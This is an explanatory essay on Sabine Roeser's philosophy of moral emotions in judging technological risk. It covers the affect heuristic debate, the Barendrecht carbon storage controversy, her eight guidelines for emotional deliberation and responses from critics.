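# Sabine Roeser on moral emotions, technological risk and AI

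## Emotion in risk research and Roeser's early theory, to 2012

Sabine Roeser is professor of ethics at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), where she has worked since 2001, and a member of 4TU.Ethics, the joint ethics centre of the Dutch technical universities. Its profile page *Sabine Roeser* lists her research subjects as risk, emotion, intuitions and art. Her central thesis is that moral emotions can help people see whether a risk is acceptable when the public and experts disagree about a technology, such as nuclear power, genetic modification or nanotechnology. Moral emotions, such as compassion, guilt and indignation, concern what is right, wrong or valuable. When Roeser began to publish on this in the mid-2000s, most researchers who studied emotion and risk treated the public's feelings as a source of error.

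### What a count of expected deaths leaves out

Quantitative risk assessment measures a risk as the probability of an unwanted outcome multiplied by its size. Analysts often then compare costs and benefits. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 neighbours, who never agreed to the risk. A second plant kills one worker every year, and its workers know this and are paid extra for it. Each plant causes one expected death a year (1/1,000 × 1,000 = 1 and 1 × 1 = 1), so an analyst who looks only at that figure has no reason to prefer either.

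The equal figures leave out consent and fairness. The neighbours are not paid for the danger they bear, while the benefits may go to people who live far away. The figures also leave out how the deaths would occur. Over thirty years the first plant has about a 97 per cent chance of killing nobody and a 3 per cent chance of at least one disaster, whereas the second will kill thirty people one at a time. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), Roeser argues that a society has opportunities to improve matters when a risk is chronic, as with road traffic, but that a nuclear meltdown may be impossible to stop once it has begun. She compares cost-benefit analysis with utilitarianism, the ethical theory that people should maximise total benefit, and thinks that both face the same objections about distribution, autonomy and motives.

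An analyst can try to correct a risk calculation by weighting factors such as consent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) notes in *The Laws of Fear* that the US Environmental Protection Agency tested its figures for arsenic in drinking water by adding 7 per cent to the monetary value of the risk, because people cannot choose or control their exposure. But somebody still has to decide that consent matters and why it is worth 7 per cent rather than 70, because multiplication does not settle either question.

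Laypeople seem to have such considerations in mind. From the 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked members of the public to rate hazards, and at first they attributed every departure from formal decision theory to bias. Slovic later changed his view. On Roeser's account of this work, laypeople's estimates of yearly deaths were close to those of experts, but their judgments of how risky an activity was differed. Slovic's group listed 18 further considerations, including voluntariness, available alternatives and a fair distribution of risks and benefits. He concluded that laypeople have their own rationality, which deserves respect alongside that of experts.

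Sunstein drew a different lesson from Slovic's collected papers. He found that participants had made large factual mistakes, overestimating deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide and underestimating deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. The researchers, not the participants, supplied the qualitative considerations and asked for ratings on seven-point scales, so someone who wrongly believes that pesticides kill large numbers of people may simply rate pesticides badly on every scale. Smoking ranked ninth among ninety hazards and marijuana 85th, and Sunstein could see no difference in consent or fairness that would explain the gap. These points weaken Slovic's claim about what causes lay judgements, but not the claim that consent and fairness matter. Sunstein himself thinks it reasonable to give special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid or that fall mainly on children.

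### The affect heuristic

Slovic's group then turned to emotion, and its results made his defence of laypeople harder to maintain. People tend to rate risky technologies as low in benefit and beneficial ones as low in risk. Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, connected this pattern with a person's overall evaluation of the technology. Those who liked it saw little risk and much benefit, and those who disliked it saw the opposite. The pattern is odd because risk and benefit probably rise together in reality, since a society has little reason to permit something dangerous that brings no gain.

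In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people first consult their feelings about a technology, then judge both its risks and its benefits by whether those feelings are good or bad. This tendency is called the affect heuristic. In their first experiment, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. Twenty-eight of them had 5.2 seconds for each rating, and the other 26 had unlimited time. If feeling is faster than analysis, time pressure should strengthen the inverse relation between rated risk and rated benefit, and it did, though unevenly. Across participants, the average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and +0.07. When calculated within each person instead, the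 average correlations were −0.45 and −0.33, a smaller difference that was borderline statistically significant.

The second experiment investigated the cause. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon read short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only about risk or only about benefit, which the texts described as either high or low. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text made no case for its benefits. Individual responses varied a good deal. The texts changed the intended rating as planned in only half of the 657 trials. Within that half, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent of the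 time and moved in the opposite direction the rest of the time.

Two decades later, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They again found that perceived risk and benefit moved in opposite directions, except that people who read that a technology brought little benefit did not come to think it riskier. The effect is therefore fairly solid, but its explanation is less certain because neither team measured how participants felt about the technologies. Finucane and colleagues accept that people may have used cognitive strategies, and they describe one in which a person works out a single net score for a technology and uses it to rate both risk and benefit. Efendic and colleagues add that people may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial"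 little more than "good".

### Dual process theory and Sunstein's objection

Many psychologists explained these findings with dual process theory, the view that the mind has a fast, intuitive system and a slow, analytical one, and they usually assign emotion to the fast system. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) similarly distinguishes "risk as feelings" from "risk as analysis". On this reading the Oregon students made a mistake. A plant's safety record is no evidence of how useful its electricity is, so a reader who raises one rating after hearing about the other is relying on a general liking rather than on relevant evidence. The Australian result fits too, since a student with five seconds has little time for analysis. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that analysis should correct feeling, but they also wrote that emotions show people what they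 value, a remark Roeser later built on.

Sunstein (2002) took the harder line in *Probability Neglect*, arguing that people feeling a strong emotion attend to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. His clearest evidence came from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the median payment to avoid losing the money rose from $1 to $18, roughly as standard theory predicts, but the median payment to avoid the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

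Sunstein also ran his own test, asking 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in water. With a plain description, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average offer from about $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, the offer rose from about $133 to $241, which is proportionally smaller, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, later reported that with a vivid description, offers did not vary at all with a tenfold change in risk.

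When the public fears shark attacks, nuclear power or terrorism far more than experts do, Sunstein sees much of the gap as "irrationality, not a rival rationality". He wants regulators to follow the statistical evidence. He treats public fear as a harm rather than as a sign that the experts have missed something. Fear is unpleasant and leads people to take wasteful precautions, so a government may sometimes have good reason to spend money on reducing it.

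Two of his own concessions limit the case. He accepts that emotional reactions to risk usually rest on thinking. He also reports that people neglect probability even when they feel no strong emotion, citing a finding by Howard Kunreuther and his colleagues that people would pay the same average insurance premium against a risk of 1 in 100,000 as against one of 1 in 10 million. A biased judgement about risk therefore doesn't prove that emotion caused the bias, and Roeser makes the same complaint about the research that dual process theory inspired.

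### Roeser's reinterpretation

In an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser set out the difficulty as a puzzle. Laypeople's judgements about risk appear to contain ethical insight, but they depend heavily on emotion, which most researchers assume is irrational. Sunstein responds by doubting that the judgements contain ethical insight, whereas Roeser rejects the assumption that emotion is irrational.

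Roeser first cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with brain damage that had greatly reduced their capacity for emotion. They did as well as before on IQ tests and could still state that lying and stealing are wrong, but they could not judge what to do in concrete situations and were inconsiderate towards other people. In the Iowa gambling task, a card game for money, they took risks that most people refuse. (Roeser locates the damage in the amygdala, which she places in the prefrontal cortex. The amygdala is in the temporal lobe, and the patients central to Damasio's argument had damage to the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex.) Roeser infers that practical rationality depends on emotion. But Finucane and colleagues also built the affect heuristic on Damasio's work, so these cases cannot settle which of the two camps is right. They suggest that people choose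 badly without emotions, but are little evidence of how often a particular emotion is right.

Roeser draws on the cognitive theory of emotions, which holds that emotions are felt but also have a content that can be right or wrong. In her example, guilt involves both pangs, without which it would not be genuine, and a belief that one has done something wrong. If that belief is false, the guilt is mistaken. Defenders of the theory disagree about how the two parts fit together. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought the belief came before the feeling, while the psychologists Robert Zajonc and Jonathan Haidt reverse the order. Roeser treats them as inseparable aspects of an emotion. Emotions in this sense differ from the "affect" studied in the experiments, which is little more than a sense that something is good or bad. Such a sense contains no judgment about consent, whereas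 indignation is always directed at something.

Roeser's first monograph, *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011), sets out her theory of affectual intuitionism. Ethical intuitionists believe that people grasp some basic moral truths directly, without deriving them from anything else. Roeser adds that these insights typically take the form of emotions that are both felt and cognitive. On her view, a person who is indignant on behalf of the first plant's neighbours recognises the wrong through that indignation, without first working out a theory of consent. Critics later disputed the theory's assumption that there is a moral truth to recognise. The theory fits the intuitionists' old insistence on particular cases, and Roeser and Pesch (2016), in *An emotional deliberation approach to risk*, accept the consequence that such ethical judgements yield no clear-cut policy guidelines.

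Roeser then matches emotions with the values they can reveal. The list below combines her magazine essay with the later paper.

| Emotion | What it can point to |
|---|---|
| Sympathy, empathy, compassion | An unfair distribution of risks and benefits |
| Indignation, resentment | Risks that people bear against their will |
| Fear, worry | A threat to well-being, or consequences nobody has foreseen |
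| Enthusiasm | Benefits to well-being |
| Disgust | Unclear moral status, as with clones or human-animal hybrids |

She trusts some of these emotions more than others. She considers fear and disgust ambiguous because they can respond to a real danger or to a phobia. Fear of flying, for example, often persists despite statistics on air safety. Her example of a well-founded fear is scientists' fear of nanotechnology. A 2007 survey found that they were more worried about it than the public on some points. Roeser reasons that because scientists know more, their fear probably reflects an understanding of the risks. That is plausible, but a worry someone reports in a survey may not be an emotion in her full sense.

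Roeser admits that mistaken emotions are difficult to correct, because there are no spectacles for emotions as there are for poor eyesight. She recommends correcting factual errors with information in a form that people can take in emotionally, and moral errors with other emotions, such as sympathy and compassion. These let people adopt another person's point of view and reconsider their first reaction, and novels and other fiction can train this capacity. This approach carries some risk of circularity, since compassion can be partial too, and Roeser offers no independent test of whether it has corrected a judgement or replaced one bias with another.

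### From influence to insight

The experiments make it likely that emotions influence judgements about risk, even if the mechanism remains open. Roeser needs the stronger claim that emotions inform those judgements, by responding to morally relevant features of a risk and bringing people's verdicts into line with them. A researcher can show influence by changing how people feel and seeing whether their ratings change. To support Roeser's claim, the researcher would have to hold expected deaths constant, vary whether the neighbours had consented, and find that indignation rises when consent is missing but not when something irrelevant changes. None of the experiments above does this. The pairings in the table rest on the meaning of the emotion words and on well-chosen examples.

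Taken alone, the Oregon experiment counts against Roeser, because information about risk changed the students' judgements of benefit, to which it was irrelevant. But the students were rating how large the risks and benefits were, whereas Roeser's claim is about moral acceptability. Someone who misjudges a plant's benefits can still be right that its neighbours never agreed to it. Probability neglect is harder to set aside, because how likely people are to die matters morally. Someone who feels the same about a 1 per cent and a 99 per cent chance of death has missed something that any sound verdict must include. Roeser's remedy is to correct emotions with facts, which amounts to conceding that they need an outside check on this point.

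Roeser sometimes claims that emotions are necessary, not just helpful. In the 2012 chapter, she writes that people need moral emotions to grasp justice, fairness and autonomy in matters of risk. Yet Sunstein holds, without appealing to feeling, that governments should be particularly concerned about risks that fall on the poor. Roeser could answer that Damasio's patients also knew the general rules and failed only in particular cases. But the comparison is strained, because a regulator who tries to keep her feelings out of a decision still has them, unlike the patients.

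Roeser's explanation of why laypeople see more than experts do has a further difficulty. She credits laypeople's emotions, but she also insists, with good reason, that experts have emotions too, from worry about nanotechnology to enthusiasm for their inventions. Emotion alone therefore cannot account for the difference, and the experts' habit of defining risk as yearly deaths looks like the simpler explanation. The more modest claim that an emotion can alert people to an ethical question, which they must then examine, avoids most of these problems.

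### The 2010 collection and the *Handbook of Risk Theory*

The opposing views first came together in *Emotions and Risky Technologies*, which Roeser (2010) edited and which has 14 chapters by philosophers and psychologists. Its three parts run from "Emotions as Distortions about Risk" to "Emotions as a Guide to Acceptable Risk".

In 2012 Roeser published the *Handbook of Risk Theory*, which she edited with Rafaela Hillerbrand, Per Sandin and Martin Peterson. As its subtitle, *Epistemology, Decision Theory, Ethics, and Social Implications of Risk*, indicates, the book was meant to bring together questions that separate disciplines had mostly handled apart. Finucane contributed a chapter on feelings in perceived risk, and other chapters cover the concepts of risk and safety, virtue ethics, responsibility, the ethics of risk communication and the fair distribution of risk. The handbook thus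 placed the moral emotions within a general theory of risk, as one topic among many.

Roeser's own chapter, *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, presents the argument from Slovic's puzzle to the cognitive theory and then applies it to the people involved. She warns that experts may favour their own technologies because of enthusiasm, funding or prestige, and advises them to imagine themselves as potential victims. Policy makers have careers at stake and often close ties with industry, so she asks them to feel responsible for all members of society.

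Roeser's assessment of public emotion varies by case. She objects that supporters of nuclear energy, in the dispute after the 2011 Fukushima accident, used "emotional", "irrational" and "badly informed" more or less as synonyms. On climate change she finds too little emotion, since people who feel no urgency have little motive to change how they live. On terrorism she largely agrees with Sunstein that fear often exceeds the danger, and she would counter it with facts and with compassion for the people whom harsh security measures may harm. The practical part of the chapter ends by proposing "emotional deliberation", in which public debates would start from emotions and discuss the concerns behind them.

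## A procedure for public debates about technology, 2012 to 2018

In 2007 Shell approached the municipality of Barendrecht, a town of about 46,000 people near Rotterdam, with a plan to pump carbon dioxide from its Pernis refinery into two empty gas fields under the town. This process, called carbon capture and storage (CCS), keeps the gas out of the atmosphere, and the Dutch government set aside €30 million for the project. Local opposition grew until a new government dropped the plan in 2010. Roeser soon cited CO2 storage as a case where authorities ignore emotions. *Choosing new technology?* (2013), the announcement of her inaugural lecture at TU Delft, lists CO2 storage alongside nuclear energy and cervical cancer vaccines. In 2016 Roeser and Pesch used Barendrecht to show how a public debate can fail, and proposed eight guidelines for running a better one.

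### The meeting in Barendrecht

Roeser and Pesch describe a local debate at which two ministers sat on the stage and began by telling the audience that its views did not really matter, because the government had already decided. The audience was furious, and its hostility ultimately led to the plan's withdrawal.

Brunsting, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues (2010) support most of this in an earlier case study, *Stakeholder participation practices and onshore CCS*. They report that the ministers approved the project on 18 November 2009 and came to the local theatre in December to explain their decision to 600 people. The audience interrupted them throughout with boos and whistles, and some people made speeches calling the process undemocratic. Brunsting and colleagues do not report the opening remark, but it would have been accurate, since the ministers had made the decision several weeks earlier.

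The claim that this meeting ended the plan is weaker. The municipality had already rejected the project in May 2009, shortly after a change in the law moved the decision from local to national level. A new coalition then took office and made local support a condition for underground storage, as DutchNews reported in *Underground CO2 storage plans on hold* (2010). The new economics minister, Maxime Verhagen, gave three reasons for stopping in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Liberalisering energiemarkten*, 2010): local support was completely lacking, the project had long delays, and Dutch CCS no longer depended on Barendrecht. He added that independent studies had found storage there safe. In *Analysis of a prominent carbon storage project failure* (2015), Van Egmond and Hekkert also cite the delays, which wore out early supporters, and weak backing from outside the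 town.

*Report on surveys among residents* (ter Mors, Terwel and Daamen 2011) gives a better idea of what residents objected to. It describes a Leiden University telephone survey of 811 of them in May 2010. Some 86 per cent called the decision process unfair, 85 per cent thought residents had too little influence, and 80 per cent thought storage would be unsafe. The belief that storage was unsafe predicted dislike of the plan most strongly. Distrust of the decision-makers, an expected fall in house prices and the perceived unfairness of the process each also predicted dislike independently. These results give some support to Roeser and Pesch's view that people were reacting to the procedure as well as to the risk, although safety mattered more. The researchers left worry out of this analysis, so it cannot show whether emotion explained anything beyond these beliefs.

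Scientists at Roeser's university disagreed about the lesson. In *Opinion please*, an article in the TU Delft newspaper Delta, the geoscientist Karl-Heinz Wolf, who had answered residents' questions, blamed activists for frightening people until they stopped listening to rational arguments. Nicole Huijts, who studied public acceptance of technology in Roeser's faculty, blamed a lack of trust, saying residents saw the government working with Shell and doubted that it was serving their interests. Roeser and Pesch's approach is much closer to Huijts's view.

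### Why participation leaves emotion out

Governments have had ways to involve the public in such decisions since the 1960s. Citizens' juries give informed advice on a policy, and consensus conferences bring a group of citizens together to assess a controversial technology. Roeser and Pesch call these and similar methods participatory risk assessment. They argue that the methods include the public but still reflect the old suspicion of its emotions. Advocates praise the public's "local knowledge" and "lay expertise" but hardly mention what people feel.

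Roeser and Pesch trace this neglect to theories of deliberative democracy, in which citizens should reach political decisions by exchanging reasons and being willing to change their minds. In many versions, citizens are expected to reason as a "generalised other", leaving aside their own needs, desires and emotions. This requirement favours people practised in detached argument. Roeser and Pesch, following the social theorists Paul Hoggett and Simon Thompson, say that it excludes others, such as working-class communities, before the discussion begins. It also treats emotions as fixed, but the cognitive theory of emotions implies that people can examine and revise them. For instance, someone who notices that she is ashamed of her contempt for the protesters has already begun to question that contempt.

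One detail of the Barendrecht case fits this diagnosis. Supporters of the project at times dismissed safety concerns as emotional or irrational. According to Brunsting and colleagues, the municipality feared that label so much that it repeatedly promised to decide on "facts and figures" and not on emotions. Cuppen, Brunsting and colleagues (2017), in *How stakeholder interactions can reduce space for moral considerations in decision making*, similarly found that all parties kept to a "goal-rational" framing, which left no room for residents' concerns about justice. Pesch is a co-author of that paper, so its finding is not independent support.

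But Barendrecht is an odd example of participatory risk assessment. The ministers came to the December meeting to explain a decision, not to hold a jury or a consensus conference. The meeting illustrates technocratic government well but is little evidence of whether citizens' juries suppress emotion. The town also didn't need emotional language to raise moral objections. The municipality complained that Barendrecht had already put up with many infrastructure projects, and that Shell would receive public money to deal with its own pollution. Brunsting and colleagues think the town mainly lacked formal power. Officials discussed the town's concerns at length, paid for independent experts and ordered extra studies, but none of this gave it a say in the decision.

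The account of deliberative democracy is also open to challenge. Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher most closely associated with the theory, is often accused of excessive rationalism. But in *Impassioned Democracy*, the political scientist Michael Neblo cites passages in which Habermas treats resentment as pointing to moral standards that hold for everyone, a view close to Roeser's own. Roeser and Pesch also base their first guideline on Habermas's ideal of a dialogue free of power.

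### The eight guidelines

Organisers can use the guidelines on their own or add them to an existing method, such as a citizens' jury.

| Guideline | What it asks of organisers |
|---|---|
| Symmetrical communication | Listen as well as inform, and welcome stories and feelings |
| Symmetrical setting | Seat everyone at a round table, or involve a large audience by asking it questions and displaying its ideas |
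| Talk about values | Keep scientific evidence from crowding out moral concerns |
| Talk about emotions | Find out what an emotion is about, especially if it persists after people have heard the evidence |
| Ask questions | Draw out the concern behind an emotion instead of telling people to be rational |
| Dialogue among all | Let participants answer and correct one another, with few interventions by experts or the chair |
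| Respect | Take seriously what people know from their work and their place in society, and treat all citizens as equals on moral questions |
| Clear procedure | Explain what will happen to people's input, when and how, and keep the outcome open |

Roeser and Pesch admit that several of these guidelines already appear in participatory methods. The ones on emotions and questions add the most. If people are still afraid after seeing the evidence, they reason, the fear is probably about something the evidence does not address, such as fairness or trust in the authorities, and the moderator's job is to find out what.

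Suppose Shell and the government had held such a meeting in 2008, before the ministers approved the project. A resident says that the idea of gas under her house frightens her. The moderator asks one of the questions that Roeser and Pesch suggest: "Under what conditions would you be less worried?" If she wants someone other than Shell to monitor the gas, her fear is partly about trust. The municipality also doubted that Shell and the government would organise the monitoring properly. If she would accept storage under the sea, she objects to the choice of a crowded town. If she imagines the gas lying just below the surface, an expert can explain that the plan was to store it more than 1,500 metres down, which only 41 per cent of residents in the Leiden survey knew.

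The moderator could then ask her, "If you were in charge, how would you solve this problem?" She would have to consider the climate as well as her street. Two thirds of the residents surveyed thought measures against global warming very desirable, but only 19 per cent thought it very likely that this plan would help. That disagreement deserved its own debate, but Brunsting and colleagues note that nobody organised one before the project began. The ministers should answer the moderator's questions too, since Roeser and Pesch want the debate to include the emotions of politicians and experts as well as those of the public.

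The guideline on procedure would have made the largest difference. By December 2009 the outcome was no longer open, and a moderator who asked 600 people about their feelings then would probably have angered them further. But Brunsting and colleagues demand more than an open outcome. They argue that the main stakeholders should have equal power over the decision. The eight guidelines give participants no vote or veto and do not settle who decides if people still disagree after careful discussion.

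The advice to let participants correct each other also has a weakness. One local politician claimed that an accident could kill 100,000 people, and a minister called CO2 "completely harmless". An audience that agrees with either speaker is unlikely to object, so experts may have to intervene more often than Roeser and Pesch would like.

### Does emotional deliberation work?

Roeser and Pesch claim that their approach is fairer than conventional participation, leads to better decisions and makes people more willing to accept the result. They support these claims with arguments and report no trial of the approach.

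The argument about fairness is the most convincing. People will find it easier to take part if they can say that a plan frightens them without first turning the fear into a technical objection. But some may find it harder. The Barendrecht municipality, for example, worked to avoid looking emotional and might have seen an invitation to discuss feelings as a trap.

The claim about better decisions depends on Roeser's wider thesis that emotions reveal morally relevant features of a risk. In a popular essay, *Emotions should be in the heart of complex political debates*, she uses the Fukushima accident as an example of what narrow methods miss. Experts had proposed higher sea barriers, but others thought a tsunami large enough to require them was unlikely, and Roeser attributes this judgement to a lack of imagination. The example is not very strong, because the warning came from experts and misjudging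 the probability would explain the failure equally well.

Acceptance is the easiest of the three to measure. Roeser and Pesch expect people to accept a decision more readily if they feel that others have heard and respected them, and in the Leiden survey a sense of unfairness was associated with opposition. But a fair procedure may not be enough, since 38 per cent of residents said that they would certainly or probably not accept the final decision, whatever it was. Acceptance is also an ambiguous measure of success, because people who feel heard may go along with a bad decision. Roeser and Pesch recognise this danger and say that public support should be a by-product of a fair procedure, never its main aim.

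Researchers have not yet published a trial comparing similar debates with and without the eight guidelines. They could randomly assign people to the two kinds of debate, give everyone the same information, and compare who speaks, what they learn and whether the losing side accepts the outcome. Work on energy has so far produced frameworks and tools. Roeser and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist drew up a longer list of questions as part of a framework for communicating about nuclear energy. In slides for an energy audience, *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*, Roeser suggests an interactive dashboard for discussing energy policy. She also cites the Dutch risk policy of 2014 as treating emotions and values as a source of insight, which suggests that the idea appealed to officials but doesn't show what effects it had. Roeser (2026) turned the approach into an *Emotional Deliberation approach infographic*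 for policy makers and people who chair debates.

The Dutch government tried to listen earlier in the process when it considered the next region, the north of the country. Verhagen told the Tweede Kamer that he wanted a dialogue with people there, and referred to the lessons of Barendrecht. Roeser and Pesch report that Groningen, in the north, also refused storage, saying it did not want to be the "drain of the Netherlands". The dialogue was a communication programme that did not follow the eight guidelines, so the refusal is weak evidence against the guidelines.

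### Art about brain-computer interfaces

Moderators can ask people to imagine another person's position, but not everyone can do this on request, and few people have experienced a technology that is still in development. In *How Art Can Contribute to Ethical Reflection on Risky Technologies*, Roeser proposes "techno-art", art that engages with such technologies, as a remedy. Roeser, Alfano and Nevejan (2018) develop the idea in *The Role of Art in Emotional-Moral Reflection on Risky and Controversial Technologies*. Their example is the brain-computer interface, which translates nervous system activity into commands for an external device and could help patients who cannot move or speak.

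In *EEG Kiss*, by Karen Lancel and Hermen Maat, two people kiss while electrodes record their brain activity, and the audience sees the data on a screen or in circles on the ground. Roeser and colleagues expect spectators to feel fascinated and somewhat uncomfortable, as if they were spying on the couple. Those feelings can lead them to ask what else a machine might reveal about a person and who might see it.

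In *Ping Body* (1995), the performance artist Stelarc connected his muscles to the internet in Luxembourg, and audiences in other European cities made him dance by remote control until he was exhausted. If he had died, the audience, the maker of the sensors, the internet providers, the technicians or Stelarc himself might have been to blame. Roeser and colleagues compare him to a paralysed patient who can communicate only through an interface. Others cannot be sure that such a patient still consents, so doctors should agree in advance on when to switch the device off. The comparison is helpful but inexact, because *Ping Body* acted on the artist's muscles and did not read his brain.

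These works are supposed to aid moral reflection by making an abstract problem concrete and provoking an emotion that people can discuss. Because good art tends to be ambiguous, it should also leave viewers freer to reach their own conclusions than a campaign image would. People often discover a technology's harms only once it is widely used and hard to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Artists can explore extreme uses well before then, which Roeser and colleagues call a "safe haven" for reflection. That description is hard to reconcile with their question about Stelarc's death, and they do ask whether artists should face ethics committees as scientists do.

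Alfano gathered evidence by interviewing participants at *Hack the Brain*, a three-day workshop for artists, scientists and engineers in Amsterdam in June 2016. Roeser and colleagues thank seven interviewees by name. Not all of the interviewees' answers supported the paper's argument. Some thought that technology had already made privacy outdated. Roeser and colleagues reply that a trend can be both avoidable and wrong. Some of the artists saw their task as making something new, with no moral purpose.

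The interviews show how makers think about their work, but Roeser and colleagues did not test its effect on audiences. In *Unleashing the Constructive Potential of Emotions*, the philosopher Steffen Steinert reports finding no empirical study in which art made people more compassionate, and suspects that much depends on how people engage with it. Roeser and colleagues partly agree, noting that an artwork about nuclear energy will come across differently in a nuclear research institute than in a public square, and that audiences may suspect manipulation. Vivian Brunsberg, a doctoral researcher in Eindhoven, has since proposed in *Feeling the Future* (2026), a post for 4TU.Ethics, that written scenarios about new biomedical methods could serve as techno-art for the people involved in a project, but she reports no measured results either.

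### From public meetings to organisations

In *Emotions, Risk, and Responsibility*, Roeser and Steinert (2023) extend the approach beyond public debates and ask how universities, companies and policy makers could use emotions when they develop or regulate technology. Engineering courses could teach students to examine their emotions along with ethical theory, and governments could try emotional deliberation in citizen panels. In a company, an engineer who feels uneasy about a cheaper and less safe design should have a chance to say so before the design is final. The chapter is a research agenda, and they write that more work is needed on how to put emotional deliberation into practice. They also warn that companies may use ethics for show, and suggest that regulators could make ethical review compulsory for some companies.

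## The 2018 book and its critics

In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, Roeser (2017) combined her theory of emotion with her proposals for public debate. (Roeser herself dates the book 2018.) She argues that decision makers should take moral emotions into account when they judge whether a technological risk is just, fair and compatible with autonomy. Much of this was familiar from her earlier papers, but the book explains more fully how people can correct mistaken emotions.

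Part I surveys how governments decide about risk. Roeser calls an approach technocratic if it relies on quantitative methods alone, and populist if it treats public emotions as fixed facts for politicians to obey or use. Her example of populism, in the Philosophers' Magazine essay *Uncertainty, Risk and Moral Emotions*, is Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. She says the government made this decision without any public debate, which is hard to accept because Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades and an ethics commission reported before parliament voted in 2011.

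In Part II, Roeser rejects dual process theory in favour of affectual intuitionism, her view that basic moral insights typically take the form of emotions. In Part III, she discusses reflection, public participation and practical cases, including nuclear energy, climate change and public health.

### How people can correct an emotion

The book compares moral emotions with colour vision. Someone who sees a red car normally comes to believe that it is red, and she knows it is red if that belief is true and justified. Similarly, someone who feels indignant about a risk normally comes to believe that the risk is wrong, and she may also know this. Both sight and emotions can mislead, so people sometimes need to check them.

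Roeser offers four kinds of check on emotions. Facts can remove a fear that rests on a false belief. Argument can expose an inconsistency, as when a man resents a small risk from a factory but drives fast past his neighbours' children. Other people's perspectives can show people what they have overlooked. People can also have emotions about their own emotions, which philosophers call meta-emotions. An engineer might feel uneasy about how little a failed safety test troubled him, and take the test more seriously. The book develops an earlier idea, that people can reflect with their emotions as well as on them, which Roeser and Steinert trace to a paper Roeser published in 2010.

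Meta-emotions are a less dependable check than the others. Steinert and Roeser (2020), in *Emotions, values and technology*, distinguish between fitting and appropriate emotions. Fear is fitting if its object is dangerous, whereas an emotion is appropriate if it conforms to social norms about what people should feel. A joke can be funny even when it would be wrong to laugh. Guilt and shame often enforce these norms. A woman who is ashamed of her anger may only have learned that women should not show rage, so her shame is not evidence that the anger is unfitting.

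### A fear that outlasts the evidence

Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant if it persists despite a contrary belief. For example, a woman who lives near the site of a planned nuclear power station may believe engineers who say that a meltdown is very unlikely, but still be afraid. Steinert and Roeser distinguish three possibilities in such cases: the belief is right and the emotion wrong, the emotion is right and the belief wrong, or both are right because they concern different things.

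A moderator could find out which applies by varying the details. If the woman would be just as afraid of a disused station with no fuel in it, her fear is probably a response to how the place looks. If she remembers that the only road out of town floods every winter, and the engineers had assumed that everyone could leave within hours, her fear reflects something their assurances left out. She and the engineers may also both be right, since a meltdown can be very unlikely and still be a catastrophe. In the essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser argues that the scale of the possible harm justifies an ethical debate even if the probability is low. She wants the debate also to cover nuclear waste, which burdens future generations for thousands of years.

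Steinert and Roeser extend this last possibility to the way a government introduces a technology. Someone may believe that a reactor is safe and still react to an unfair decision about it. This is in tension with their definition of fit, on which fear presents its object as dangerous and anger presents it as offensive. If the reactor is safe and only the procedure was unfair, anger is fitting and fear is not. The fear could still lead a moderator to the grievance, as they allow when they write that unfitting emotions can reveal people's values, but it would then be a clue to the injustice rather than a perception of it.

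They also think that anger about a decision may affect how people see the technology itself. If so, a badly run meeting could make a safe reactor feel dangerous, much as information about risk changed the Oregon students' ratings of benefit. People also tend to overestimate how intensely they will react to an event and underestimate how quickly they will recover, so the woman may be wrong even if she is certain that she could never relax beside the power station.

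Steinert and Roeser warn against dismissing a recalcitrant emotion, because it may have deeper grounds than the person can yet explain. This is good advice for moderators, but they also need to know when to stop looking for such grounds. If every persistent fear might rest on an undiscovered reason, questioning could never show that a fear is mistaken. One reasonable point to stop would be when imagined changes in danger, consent and fairness all leave the fear unchanged.

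### Hayenhjelm on moral knowledge and laypeople

Kalf reviewed the book for a Dutch philosophy journal in *Boekbespreking* (2018). In 2020 *Science and Engineering Ethics* published a symposium with commentaries by the philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm, Sven Nyholm and Steffen Steinert, who was a colleague of Roeser's at Delft. Roeser answered all three in *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions: Reply to Critics* (2020).

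Hayenhjelm accepts that people may need emotions to recognise a wrong that is in front of them, such as someone leaving a baby in the hot sun. Decisions about risk are seldom like that, because the future victims may be unknown and officials usually work from a description. She thinks people could acquire general moral knowledge by reason alone. She adds that whoever describes an abstract case has already influenced what stands out in it.

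Roeser replies that moral emotions "paradigmatically" track moral truths, that is, in typical cases. People can reason about ethics in the abstract without emotion, but someone who had learned ethics only from a book would probably judge particular situations badly. She adds that emotions can respond to distant events, and that reason is fallible in complex cases too.

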